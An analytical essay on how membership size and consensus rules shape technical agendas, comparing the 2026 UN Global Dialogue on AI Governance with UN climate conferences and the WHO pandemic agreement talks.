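### Proposals in the safety session

The safety cluster met for almost three hours on the second morning. Paula Bogantes Zamora of Costa Rica and Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, co-chaired it. The United Nations' automatic transcript, *Thematic discussion 3*, shows that the opening speeches and first panel were more technical than UN meetings are reputed to be.

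Several speakers discussed rules that use the same word for different things. Syed Ahmed of the Indian technology company Infosys said the company had tried to use AI to match one set of rules to another and found it harder than expected. He said "transparency" under an international standard means that a company can explain its model's decisions, while under the EU's AI Act it means that the company can produce evidence such as system logs. A company could meet one requirement and fail the other. Ahmed wanted regulators to compare the detailed controls behind each principle rather than rely on shared vocabulary.

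Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, gave a more encouraging example. He said Japan had been comparing the G7's code of conduct for AI developers with the framework used in Southeast Asia, and had found many more similarities than gaps.

Costa Rica had a specific proposal, which Bogantes Zamora called "minimal viable interoperability". Before the 2027 session, countries would work on:

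- shared terms and comparable categories of risk
- consistent documentation of AI systems
- incident reports that regulators in different countries can exchange
- methods for testing models in many languages

Countries would later move towards accepting one another's tests and audits. This is close to a specific commitment because it includes tasks and a date, but it leaves out who would do the work.

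Incident reporting came up repeatedly. Nouf Alhameli, an adviser to the foreign ministry of the United Arab Emirates, said that if an AI system fails in one country, regulators elsewhere have no guaranteed way of learning about it before the same failure happens in their own countries. Latvia's representative described such a case, in which developers collecting data for a European language model had to remove millions of articles planted by a coordinated disinformation network. Any model trained on those articles would have picked up the network's version of events, and Latvia had no channel for warning other developers.

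This is some of the best evidence from the AI forums that new members can strengthen a technical agenda. Latvia is a small country with no frontier developer, and neither it nor Costa Rica had its own seat at Bletchley. Latvia's delegate described a hazard in enough detail for a laboratory to test for it, and asked for shared standards on where training data comes from. Latvia might have raised the same point through the EU, which was at Bletchley, but the detail came from people who had cleaned the data.

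Speakers also discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf. Bogantes Zamora wanted ways to verify an agent's identity, trace who had authorised it and withdraw its permissions. Finlay recalled that on the first day Secretary-General António Guterres had stressed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods for checking them. She called for precautionary action on the most severe risks.

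The number of speakers limited how far anyone could develop these ideas. Five panellists shared 25 minutes, and the moderator cut off a member of the UN's scientific panel who was about to explain which regions suffer most from incompatible rules. During the statements that followed, microphones switched off automatically when a speaker's time ran out. This cut off the delegate from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, who had just started to explain the agency's work on AI in customs and shipping.

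Broadening membership leaves less time for each speaker, regardless of vetoes or the newcomers' priorities. If a session has 60 minutes for statements, 20 speakers can have three minutes each, but 60 speakers can have only one. Written submissions avoid this problem, but they don't let delegates ask questions.

### What the co-chairs recorded as agreed

The Dialogue's overall co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas in which the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence". The first is AI's promise for development, provided that people weigh its risks and countries build capacity. The second is the persistent divide between countries in computing power, data and skills. The third is human rights, particularly the protection of children,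 and the fourth is international cooperation.

Little of the safety session appears in those four areas.

| Point raised in the safety session | Closest wording in the four areas |
|---|---|
| Compatible rules | "Inclusive and interoperable approaches" |
| Ability to oversee AI | "Technical and institutional capacity" |
| Shared tests, including multilingual ones | None |
| Exchange of incident reports | None |
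| Controls on AI agents | None |
| Baselines for frontier systems | None |

The omissions show that the co-chairs did not count these points as areas of general agreement, but not that anyone rejected them. López and Tammsaar were looking for themes common to two days of discussion, and three of the four clusters covered other subjects. A detailed proposal on incident reports was unlikely to become a theme of the whole meeting, however well it was received in its own session.

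The co-chairs also had to judge what counted as "convergence". They included human rights, although EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, and none to human rights in those of Türkiye and Japan. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law. The co-chairs may have been right, since a government can support something without mentioning it, but their list is weak evidence of what 163 delegations would sign.

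Even so, the co-chairs' UN summary covers danger more than the New Delhi declaration does. It mentions AI's risks, harms to children and human rights, none of which appear in the declaration that 90 states endorsed. If involving more states made a text vaguer, the UN summary should have been the vaguer of the two. The most likely explanation is that no government had to sign the summary, so López and Tammsaar could write down what they had heard without first satisfying the United States or anyone else.

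The list is closer to governments' priorities than to those of the other participants. It has a separate area for the divide between countries but none for safety, even though most non-governmental groups had ranked safety first and speakers from the more than 1,000 organisations attending alternated with government speakers in the safety session.

Civil society may have had more influence on the third area. Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* shows how strongly civil society coalitions pressed for human rights, even when writing about capacity-building. They wanted the summary to reaffirm the role of the UN's human rights office. This suggests that non-governmental participants may not keep a forum focused on technical hazards, because the groups that attend may have other priorities.

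### The "Dialogue of Dialogues"

A forum this large could preserve technical work by having it done elsewhere and reported back. The programme for the second afternoon included a 90-minute plenary, "Dialogue of Dialogues", for reflecting on the earlier sessions and on how different initiatives complement one another. *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (Chatham House, 2026) describes a more ambitious version, in which the UN would link existing efforts on AI governance and smaller coalitions would move ahead on particular problems without waiting for all 193 members.

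Some coalitions would pool computing power to depend less on the United States and China. In others, governments, researchers and AI companies would agree on standards for a single problem, such as detecting deepfakes or preventing AI-generated images of child abuse. Countries outside the coalition could adopt the standard later. This approach resembles Barrett's advice to break the climate problem into separate but linked agreements, and it means that not every state has to accept a precise clause.

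The UN's own projects show why someone needs to do the linking. On the same afternoon, UN officials presented an expanded online directory of the organisation's work on AI, which holds more than 1,000 initiatives according to the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Speaking about capacity-building, a UNESCO official counted 623 initiatives across 66 UN bodies and said that only 87 involved more than one body. The directory has a new page for training and fellowships, so one of the Dialogue's most concrete results was a service for capacity-building.

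Chatham House accepts that the approach can't bind the United States or China. It expects the main benefits to go to other countries, which could make their rules compatible and spare companies from repeating the same tests. If handled badly, the approach could cause more fragmentation. Regulators would be no better off than Ahmed found them if a dozen coalitions each defined a dangerous model differently.

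The Dialogue's lack of binding force severely limits what it can do about frontier risk, because nearly all frontier developers are in the United States and China. A coalition of other states could still test the models it buys and share reports of failures, but it could not stop a dangerous training run in either country.

Aneja and Gupta doubt that more discussion of any kind will help. They argue that researchers and affected communities have documented many of AI's harms for years, and that the Dialogue has no authority to turn that evidence into obligations. They want the Dialogue to separate questions that need further debate from harms that are already well established, and to use the established harms to press for mandatory disclosures and enforceable limits. They also propose replacing one-off consultations with regular regional meetings that have real influence over the agenda.

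Their first proposal would make the technical agenda more precise, but it would also give governments something to veto. The Dialogue passed by consensus partly because it required so little of its members. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) likewise describes how including everyone makes the process legitimate but also makes it harder to agree on anything substantial.

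In the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, several participants thought the meeting had gone fairly well, and more than one saw it as the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found what was said there abstract. That is a fair criticism of the co-chairs' four areas, but a less fair one of the delegates who talked about system logs and poisoned training data.

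### New York in May 2027

The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. In October, the President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea as its co-chairs. The Center on International Cooperation expects them to work towards "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance. This is a harder task than their predecessors had, because it will require governments to agree and not merely to speak.

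That will test the effect of a large membership more directly than Geneva did. If shared incident reporting or multilingual testing survives in a text governments negotiate, a universal forum will have produced something useful on technical risk. If the text repeats the four areas from Geneva, consensus will more plausibly be to blame than it was in 2026, when two diplomats wrote the summary themselves. CCG Delhi had suggested working groups on each theme between the two sessions, which would give delegates more than three minutes to discuss the details.

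On 23 November 2026 Guterres asked for much more, calling on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue it. The Dialogue is an obvious place to negotiate the framework, but its mandate covers only one more session, more than six months before the deadline. Governments would have to finish by May, extend the mandate or negotiate elsewhere.

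## The climate conferences

At its second session, the UN Dialogue will try to get nearly 200 governments to agree on a text about a technical danger, as the UN climate conferences have tried to do since 1995. These conferences show what a very large membership blocks and what it adds, though they offer no comparison between a small membership and a later, larger one, because most of the world joined early. Smaller groups of powerful states also worked on climate change in the same years, which gives a rough idea of what they would have agreed without everyone else.

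### Consensus by default

A Conference of the Parties (COP) is the yearly meeting of the governments that have ratified the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). The parties are now 197 states and the EU. Most negotiate through blocs, such as the Group of 77 and China, the Alliance of Small Island States and the EU, and a country can belong to more than one.

Two subsidiary bodies do the detailed work, one on scientific and technological advice and the other on implementation. They meet in Bonn each June and again during the COP. Every party can take part and any party can object, so moving a subject to these bodies does not protect it from a veto. In June 2026 they adopted their agendas on the first day. But on many subjects delegates could not agree to send any record of their progress to the November conference, according to IISD's *Progress Hard to Find at 2026 Bonn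 Climate Change Conference* (2026).

Rule 42 of the draft rules for the first COP, held in Berlin in 1995, would have let two thirds of the parties pass a decision if every attempt at consensus failed, as Depledge (2024) explains in *Guest post*. Members of the oil exporters' group OPEC, mainly Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, objected because they wanted to be able to block a stronger treaty that governments were about to consider in Berlin. The United States and France also insisted on consensus for decisions about money. The conference applied all the draft rules except rule 42, and it still does, so it makes decisions by consensus.

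US lobbyists with links to fossil fuel and car companies advised the oil exporters. Depledge describes them passing notes or whispering to the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations during meetings to prompt one objection after another. Eventually the chair, Raúl Estrada Oyuela of Argentina, banned anyone without a government badge from the floor. Like the civil society groups at the UN Dialogue, the lobbyists could not object to a text themselves, but they found governments willing to object for them.

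The states that blocked the voting rule were members from the beginning, so a smaller forum would have helped only if it had excluded them. The 117 parties at the first COP could already veto one another's proposals.

Governments have never agreed on what consensus means, and much depends on the chair. In Cancún in 2010, the Mexican president of the conference overruled Bolivia and said that one delegation had no right to a veto. Two years later in Doha, the Qatari president ignored Russia's request to speak and declared an amendment adopted. Russia then demanded a review of how the conferences make decisions, and the dispute blocked the work of one subsidiary body for a whole session in 2013.

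### Attendance and workload

The number of people at the COPs has grown far faster than the number of states.

| Conference | Everyone | Government delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin, 1995 | Under 4,000 | About 1,000 named |
| Average for 2015–2019 | Nearly 22,000 | Over 8,000 named |
| Belém, 2025 (registered) | 56,118 | 23,509 |
| Antalya, 2026 (registered, provisional) | 92,934 | 18,812, or over 34,000 with "overflow" badges |

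The delegate counts in the first two rows come from McSweeney's *How delegations at COP climate summits have changed over time* (2021) and leave out "overflow" delegates, whom governments could nominate without listing their names. The Belém figures come from Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025), and the Antalya figures come from Carbon Brief's *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP31?* (2026).

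Even the delegate counts overstate the number of negotiators, because countries such as Brazil give some of their badges to non-governmental organisations. Guests of the host country also inflate the totals. More than 14,000 people registered for Antalya as guests of Turkey, while Brazil had about 1,000 guests on the equivalent list a year earlier. These guests do not negotiate, so their numbers are weak evidence of whether the conference is too large to reach decisions.

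The workload has grown as well. The first COP had one agenda. At Antalya, five bodies each had their own, and the presidency counted 36 items on which governments agreed, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. McSweeney cites a study by the European Capacity Building Initiative, which found that sessions with more agenda items also had significantly more government participants. The correlation does not show which caused which, because a longer agenda requires more negotiators, but a larger delegation can also pursue more of its own interests.

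The recent growth in COP attendance came mostly from delegates of states that were already members. At least 180 parties have attended every COP since 2005, and total attendance has multiplied since then.

A long agenda is hardest on small delegations. Trinidad and Tobago registered four people for Antalya and Eritrea three, while Brazil registered 1,994. Four people dividing 36 items would have nine each, often with sessions at the same time. Widening a forum's scope can therefore reduce its effective membership, because states with few experts may attend every session but don't have enough people to cover them all. Blocs help, since one negotiator can follow a subject for forty island states, but each state then has less say over its own position.

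### Arguments about what to discuss

Delegates to the subsidiary bodies' session in Bonn in June 2025 could not begin formal negotiations for almost two days because they had not agreed on an agenda. A group of developing countries including India, China and Saudi Arabia wanted separate items on rich countries' duty to provide climate finance and on trade measures such as the EU's charge on carbon-intensive imports. The EU and other rich countries objected. Governments settled the dispute by holding consultations on finance and discussing trade under existing items.

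Before the Belém conference that November, governments proposed eight more items, according to the Japanese edition of the conference summary, Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2025年ベレン気候変動会議のサマリー* (2026). Brazil avoided another dispute by moving four of them into consultations run by its own presidency, and these led to the conference's main decision. The four again included finance and trade, but also an item, requested by small island states, on the gap between countries' pledges and the 1.5°C limit on warming. So a proposal to add to the agenda can be an attempt to return to the central danger.

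The result at Belém still gives critics some support. Governments started a three-year dialogue on trade, a subject new to the formal talks, but did not agree on a plan for moving away from fossil fuels, which cause most of the warming. However, the trade dialogue did not cause the plan's failure. The World Resources Institute attributes the failure to opposition from oil-producing states, which would have objected even if the plan had been the only item on the agenda.

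The rules also make it easier to add work than to finish it. Under draft rule 16, any item that governments do not complete goes automatically onto the next agenda unless they decide otherwise. "Adoption of the rules of procedure" has been on the agenda since 1995, and Depledge describes the yearly consultations on it as almost perfunctory.

In November 2024 more than twenty prominent figures signed an open letter asking for changes to the climate conferences. They included former UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon and Christiana Figueres, who led the UNFCCC when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. They wanted smaller, more frequent meetings at which governments would report on how they were carrying out existing promises instead of negotiating new ones. They also asked for stricter criteria for choosing host countries, a stronger role for scientists and fairer representation, but did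 not propose expelling any states.

### How the small islands won the 1.5°C limit

For years, most large economies treated 2°C as the limit for warming. Small island states calculated that they could lose much of their land at 2°C, and they began demanding a limit of 1.5°C before the 2009 Copenhagen conference. Together these states produce well under 1% of the world's emissions, so a forum that chose its members by their share of emissions would not have invited them.

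In Copenhagen, they got only a promise to consider their proposed limit by 2015. In Cancún a year later, governments formally adopted 2°C and agreed to review whether it was strict enough.

The structured expert dialogue, a series of meetings between June 2013 and February 2015, was part of this review. More than 70 experts presented evidence, and delegates from any country could question them. Two facilitators, the Swiss ecologist Andreas Fischlin and the Chinese economist Zou Ji, wrote the report, and governments did not negotiate its conclusions. The facilitators rejected 2°C as a safe "guardrail" and preferred to call it a "defence line", with less warming being better. They also acknowledged that the science on 1.5°C was less robust, because researchers had studied it less.

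The islands could cite the dialogue to anyone who called their demand purely political. But it could not commit governments to anything, and Saudi Arabia resisted drawing formal conclusions from it. The final push in Paris in December 2015 was diplomatic. Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, had assembled a "High Ambition Coalition" that grew to include the EU, the United States and scores of developing countries.

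In the Paris Agreement, governments set the goal of holding warming "well below 2°C" and "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C. At the insistence of the United States, the accompanying decision states that the agreement's article on climate losses provides no basis for liability or compensation. The island states seem to have given up a possible claim for damages in exchange for the 1.5°C goal.

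Vulnerable members therefore made the technical goal of a nearly universal forum more precise and more demanding. They also changed the research, because governments in Paris asked the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, for a special report on 1.5°C. The report, published in October 2018, found that coral reefs would decline by a further 70–90% at 1.5°C and by more than 99% at 2°C, and that staying near 1.5°C would require net carbon dioxide emissions to reach zero around 2050.

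Follow-through has been much weaker. Øvrebø (2026) writes in *Dette skjedde på COP31* that a report presented in Antalya showed the 1.5°C limit to be out of reach. In *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*, Stiell (2026), who heads the UNFCCC, says the world is on course for about 2.6°C of warming if governments carry out all their current pledges, and that without UN cooperation it would have been well over 4°C. He has an obvious interest in crediting his own organisation. He also reports that over 90% of new renewable power projects now produce electricity more cheaply than fossil fuels, and that price advantage would have reduced emissions under almost any agreement.

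### A report that governments would not "welcome"

Two months after the special report appeared, the COP met in Katowice, Poland. Most countries wanted a text that would "welcome" the report. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused, which according to Depledge blocked the text. They would have accepted "note", which does not imply approval. All four belonged to the panel that had approved the report's summary, and the COP itself had requested the report. In the end, the conference welcomed the report's "timely completion" and invited countries to use it.

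The episode shows that a few objectors can stop a large forum from endorsing a technical finding when it decides by consensus. The objectors had much less power over what governments and companies did with the evidence. Britain made net zero by 2050 a legal requirement the following year, on advice that drew heavily on the report, and at the 2021 conference in Glasgow governments resolved to pursue the 1.5°C limit.

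Requiring consensus has done more harm when the text was itself the policy. At the Glasgow conference, China, India and South Africa objected at the last minute to a call to phase out coal, and "phaseout" became "phase down". At Belém, Saudi Arabia and Russia would not accept a plan for moving away from fossil fuels, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *COP30 decisions*, and later drafts did not mention the plan.

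### Two attempts with fewer countries

President Barack Obama launched the Major Economies Forum in March 2009. Its 17 members, including the United States, China, India and the EU, produced about four fifths of the world's emissions. The forum closely resembled the one of key countries that Victor had recommended.

The leaders of the Major Economies Forum met in L'Aquila, Italy, in July 2009 and recognised the scientific view that warming should not exceed 2°C. This was an advance, since China and India had not previously accepted a number. However, the large developing countries would not agree to halve global emissions by 2050. Even with 17 members instead of nearly 200, the forum could agree only to what its least willing members would accept.

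The forum worked better as a place to start voluntary projects, such as a regular meeting of energy ministers on clean technology. In September 2021, President Joe Biden used a meeting of the forum to announce a plan with the EU to cut methane emissions by 30% between 2020 and 2030. A small group had drafted this specific pledge, and more than 100 countries had joined by the time it was formally launched at the much larger Glasgow conference.

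The Copenhagen conference in December 2009 was a harder test, because a small group tried to write the full conference's main decision. When the official negotiations stalled, the Danish hosts gathered about two dozen leaders to draft a text. The United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the last disputes among themselves.

The Copenhagen Accord was short but substantive. The leaders endorsed the 2°C limit and asked countries to submit emissions pledges by 31 January 2010. Rich countries promised nearly $30 billion over three years and committed to a goal of raising $100 billion a year by 2020. An earlier draft also set a target of halving global emissions by 2050, but China opposed it and the leaders removed it.

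Most delegations first saw the text hours before they had to decide on it. In the final session, six countries opposed it: Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua, Sudan, Tuvalu and Venezuela. Some objected to the secrecy and some to the content, and Tuvalu thought the 2°C limit was far too weak. Without consensus, the conference only "took note" of the text, meaning that it acknowledged the document without adopting it.

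The Accord was more successful than its reception suggested. Countries responsible for most of the world's emissions submitted pledges, and in Cancún the full conference adopted much of its content. The small group had settled the terms, but the rest of the membership accepted them only after another year and a less secretive process.

The three texts also allow a rough comparison.

| Forum | Size | Small island states taking part | Result on 1.5°C |
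|---|---|---|---|
| Major Economies Forum, July 2009 | 17 | None | No mention |
| Copenhagen drafting group, December 2009 | About two dozen | Grenada and the Maldives | Promise to consider it by 2015 |
| Paris conference, December 2015 | Nearly 200 | The whole alliance | In the agreement |

The step from L'Aquila to Copenhagen is the more informative one, because the two were only five months apart and the science had hardly changed. By 2015, there was more evidence about 1.5°C, and American policy was different. Two island states were enough to get 1.5°C into the Copenhagen text. A small forum could have had the same benefit by giving a few seats to the most exposed countries, if the big emitters had chosen to offer them.

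### The collapse in Antalya

The Antalya conference ended on 22 November 2026, nearly 50 hours late, without adopting its main political decision. The draft decision did not mention fossil fuels by name. Øvrebø reports that the EU, Norway, Panama, Vanuatu and the Marshall Islands were among those that refused to support it.

At Antalya, the least willing parties limited how strong the agreement could be, as Underdal's law predicts, but the most willing refused to accept a weak one, and no text satisfied both. At the New Delhi AI summit, by contrast, nearly all the Bletchley countries endorsed the weaker text. No signatory in New Delhi seems to have felt it had as much to lose from a weak text as the Marshall Islands had. Members who would suffer most from a danger may protect a technical agenda by refusing to sign.

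Who was to blame is in dispute. The EU's climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, said that a small minority had hijacked the process. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, published by a network that campaigns for developing countries, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) write that many of those countries would have accepted the draft and that the EU's threat to walk out wrecked it. In both accounts a minority prevented a decision, but they identify different minorities. The United States, a reluctant power, sent no delegation, but its absence was not enough to produce agreement.

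Governments still agreed on much of the technical work. They set up an expert group to improve the indicators for measuring adaptation to climate change, and agreed on arrangements for the Adaptation Fund and the UN's climate technology centre. But Chatterjee and Kung also list failures, including the work programme on cutting emissions and guidance on what national pledges should contain. The need for consensus allowed useful technical decisions on subjects where few members had much to lose, but blocked those closest to the cause of climate change.

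Some 80 countries also backed a voluntary electrification goal outside the formal negotiations. Stiell puts their share of the global economy at around half.

### Proposals for reform

Hoekstra has said that the EU will propose changes to the voting rules, but admits that they will be hard to pass. Negotiators had already listed a seven-eighths majority as an option in 1996. *To reform climate COPs, we should start with the voting rules*, an opinion article in Climate Home News, proposes it again, or alternatively a majority of both developed and developing countries. If all 197 states voted, the rules would work as follows.

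| Rule | Votes needed | Votes that can block |
|---|---|---|
| Strict consensus | No objections | 1 |
| Seven eighths | 173 | 25 |
| Three quarters | 148 | 50 |
| Two thirds | 132 | 66 |

The article argues too confidently that such a rule would almost certainly have allowed much stronger language at the last four COPs. Saudi Arabia and Russia could not have blocked the fossil fuel plan in Belém by themselves, but only a little over 80 countries openly supported it, far short of the 132 needed. Many silent governments might have voted for it, or they might have been content to let others object. A seven-eighths rule would not have saved the Antalya draft either, because the EU's 27 members could still have voted it down.

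Adopting a voting rule also requires consensus, so governments that benefit from the veto can keep it. In 2011, Papua New Guinea and Mexico tried to get around this by proposing to amend the Convention itself, which takes only a three-quarters majority. But the amendment would have applied only to governments that ratified it, and it never had enough support.

Norway's climate minister has also questioned how often the conferences should take place, how large they should be and whether national leaders need to meet at the same time. On 3 December Stiell announced reforms to give successive conferences more continuity, but these do not end the consensus requirement, according to The Straits Times' *UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks* (2026). Reducing the number of visitors would save money and lower demand for hotel rooms, but every country that now has a veto would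 keep it.

### Lessons for AI forums

An AI forum could adopt rule 16 more easily than a voting rule. Under it, the Seoul ministers' unfinished work on risk thresholds would have gone onto the Paris agenda automatically, and the French hosts would have needed the other governments' agreement to drop it. The agenda would grow longer every year, but a forum could limit this by letting unfinished items lapse after, say, three meetings unless members renew them.

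The structured expert dialogue is also worth copying, since it let governments question scientists but not veto the report. Its pace is a problem, though, because it took 20 months from the first meeting to the last. At the rate of growth the UN's AI panel reports, the length of tasks that AI agents can handle would increase between 7-fold and 32-fold in that time.

The islands' success will be harder to repeat in AI safety forums, because the islands could express their demand as a number everyone understood. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from. Governments have an agreed method for converting other greenhouse gases into the same unit, and several independent groups measure the world's temperature. Delegates in Paris could debate whether to aim for 1.5°C or 2°C without disputing the unit of measurement.

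Frontier AI has no equivalent unit. The computing power used to train a model is easiest to count, but the amount needed for a given level of performance keeps falling, so a limit that covers every dangerous model this year may miss some in two years. Tests of what a model can do are closer to the danger, but their results depend on the tasks, the tools available to the model and how hard testers try to get its best performance. A score for cyberattacks also cannot be converted into one for biological weapons.

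A country that fears AI-assisted attacks on its hospitals could demand that developers make their models safer, but it could not yet propose a target as precise as 1.5°C for 190 other governments to accept or refuse. Even if a large AI forum includes the most exposed countries, they may lack such a target until testers agree on comparable measurements.

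## The WHO pandemic agreement talks

Laboratories in any country can read a virus's genetic sequence and compare it with others, so governments negotiating about pandemics have a better common measurement than AI testers do. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) still took more than three years to adopt a pandemic agreement. As of December 2026, no government can sign it because the members have not settled what countries that supply samples of dangerous pathogens will get in return.

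The WHO's governing assembly set up a negotiating body in December 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and opened it to every member state. The first full draft of the agreement cites a "catastrophic failure" to show solidarity and equity in the response to COVID-19 as the reason for the talks (WHO, 2023). Fair access to vaccines was therefore within their scope from the start, and was not added through a later expansion of membership.

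### Adoption without the United States

Slovakia, whose prime minister is sceptical of COVID-19 vaccines, forced a committee vote on the agreement on 19 May 2025, according to Reuters' *World Health Organization Members Vote in Favour of Global Pandemic Agreement* (2025). The committee voted 124 to 0 in favour, with 11 abstentions. IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025) lists the abstainers as Bulgaria, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Italy, Jamaica, the Netherlands, Paraguay, Poland, Russia and Slovakia. The full assembly adopted the agreement by consensus the next day.

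Another 59 countries, including the United States, missed the committee vote, according to World Socialist Web Site's *After 4 years of negotiations, World Health Assembly adopts toothless Pandemic Agreement* (2025). Health Policy Watch's *Country After Country Endorses Pandemic Agreement In Enormous Show Of Support* reports that 173 states had lined up to speak in favour. These must have included at least 38 of the 59, so most of the absent countries were not protesting. The United States stayed away deliberately, because President Trump had ordered its withdrawal from the WHO in January and ended its part in the negotiations.

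Slovakia could force a vote but not block the text, since the WHO's constitution lets a two-thirds majority adopt a treaty. A single objector has more power at a climate conference. But a majority cannot make a country ratify, and an agreement without the main vaccine-producing countries would deliver few vaccines, so negotiators sought consensus.

### Four subjects in three texts

The wording changed a good deal across the first draft of February 2023, WHO's negotiating text of October 2023 and the agreement WHO adopted (WHO, 2025).

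| Subject | February 2023 | October 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease surveillance | WHO teams get "rapid access to outbreak areas"; countries "should" review one another's preparedness | Peer review "no later than 31 December 2026" | Countries "progressively strengthen" surveillance and assess their own preparedness |
| Laboratory safety | Oversight of work that makes organisms more dangerous, to "prevent accidental release" | Measures against "inadvertent laboratory release" | "Laboratory biological risk management" |
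| Animals and people | Action on causes such as "land use change, wildlife trade" | "International norms and guidelines to prevent zoonoses" | "Prevention at source", with "non-binding" guidelines |
| Samples and benefits | WHO gets 20% of production, half of it donated | Firms working under contract also count as recipients of samples | "Targeting 20%", with at least 10% donated |

During the talks, the surveillance commitments expanded to cover more hazards but became less specific. The peer review that was optional in February 2023 had a deadline by October, but the adopted article on preparedness does not include one. Each country must strengthen its surveillance only "subject to the availability of resources". The list of hazards to monitor now includes diseases spread by carriers such as mosquitoes.

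The dispute was partly about money. GHTC (2025), a coalition that promotes research on global health, reports that the United States and the EU wanted ambitious surveillance duties and that the Africa Group resisted them as unaffordable and unfair. Poorer countries asked for funds to carry out the duties but never got the full amount. A forum of rich countries would probably have kept the stronger wording, but that wording would have applied mostly to places that already had good laboratories.

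The laboratory safety provisions lost the most precision. The first draft would have required countries to apply international standards to laboratories that genetically alter organisms to make them spread more easily or cause worse disease. By October the prevention article covered accidents and misuse in laboratories generally, with measures on training, transport and access to sensitive areas. The adopted articles on prevention and research still require attention to biosafety, but they don't mention accidental release or this kind of genetic alteration.

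None of the three texts names the governments behind these changes. It would be surprising if the laboratory wording was lost because poorer countries resisted it, since much of the research in question takes place in rich countries and China.

The adopted text is firmer on animal diseases in one respect. Each country must now have plans or programmes covering the spread of infections from animals to people, including "prevention at source". But the articles on prevention no longer mention the wildlife trade, and countries must recognise the importance of protecting "livelihoods and food security". Global Policy Forum's *World Health Assembly 2025* (2025) criticises the lack of mandatory measures against underlying causes such as deforestation and intensive animal farming. Prevention was still among the most contentious subjects in February 2025, according to Governing Pandemics Snapshot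 (2025).

### Samples in exchange for vaccines

The fourth subject, pathogen access and benefit-sharing, is a case of issue linkage. Countries where new diseases appear have samples and genetic data that vaccine developers need, and countries with manufacturers have vaccines that everyone needs in a pandemic. The agreement sets out the bargain in outline and leaves the details to an annex. Combined with the points on which negotiators have since moved closer together, it would work roughly like this:

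1. A laboratory finds a dangerous pathogen, and the country assesses the risk.
2. The country notifies the WHO.
3. It makes samples and the genetic sequence available through approved laboratories and databases, with a permanent identifier attached to each so that others can trace their use.
4. A manufacturer that takes part signs a binding contract with the WHO.
5. If the WHO declares a pandemic emergency, the manufacturer gives it rapid access to a target of 20% of production as the products are made. At least 10% of production is a donation, and the rest of the WHO's share is reserved at affordable prices.
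6. The WHO distributes the products according to health risk and need.

A manufacturer making 50 million doses a month would have to donate at least 5 million of them. It would also aim to reserve another 5 million for the WHO to buy, with some flexibility over that amount.

The 20% share, the main benefit for a country that reports a new virus, applies only in a pandemic emergency. If the country reports the virus early enough for health workers to contain it, the country gets no vaccines under that clause, so better early warning makes the share less valuable to the country that gives it. Benefits in smaller emergencies depend on the annex, and the agreement promises only "options" for access to products.

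This explains why developing countries care so much about early benefits. In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, Ramakrishnan (2026) quotes a delegate who would not accept a duty to share samples until rich countries agree to contracts and early benefits. The publisher, Third World Network, campaigns for developing countries.

### Did equity displace prevention?

There is a reasonable case that broad membership diluted the technical agenda. The agreement's most exact figures concern vaccine supplies, while the laboratory clause no longer describes the danger. The dispute over benefits has also delayed everything else. The agreement cannot take effect without the annex, so its duties on surveillance and animal diseases do not yet bind anyone, even though governments have agreed on the wording.

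The counterargument is that countries would not supply the samples without something in return. Indonesia stopped sharing H5N1 bird flu samples with the WHO in 2007, after an Australian company used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not have been able to afford. In 2011, WHO members responded with a framework for sharing flu viruses and the benefits from them. If other countries behaved as Indonesia did, a purely technical agreement would leave scientists without the data they need for prevention.

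But scientists sometimes share data without a promise of vaccines for anyone, as they did when they published the first genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020. Promising benefits in return matters most when a government controls the samples and has time to bargain.

The equity provisions also ended up weaker than the first argument implies. Under the first draft, governments would have promised to support temporary waivers of intellectual property rights in a pandemic, so that more factories could make vaccines. In the adopted agreement, they reaffirm existing trade rights and promise technology transfer "as mutually agreed". Third World Network was already complaining in October 2023, in *INB Bureau proposes unbalanced draft negotiating text; no concrete deliverables on equity*, that the draft negotiating text mainly served developed countries.

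Both prevention and equity therefore became weaker, which would not have happened if countries had simply traded one for the other. Each group of countries seems instead to have softened the duties it would have had to pay for. Equity was probably part of the exchange for samples and surveillance, but that does not explain the missing wording on dangerous laboratory work. No one has shown that developing countries wanted that wording removed or got anything in return.

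### The unfinished annex

Members have negotiated the annex since July 2025 in a new working group, also open to every state. They missed their first deadline, the May 2026 assembly, which gave them another year. An assembly held earlier than planned could have adopted the annex at the end of 2026, but *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reported in July that negotiators thought this unlikely.

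The latest round of talks ended on 13 November without a deal on the annex. Governments now aim to finish it in time for the assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The agreement will open for signature only after the assembly adopts the annex. Sixty countries must then join before it takes effect, which could take years.

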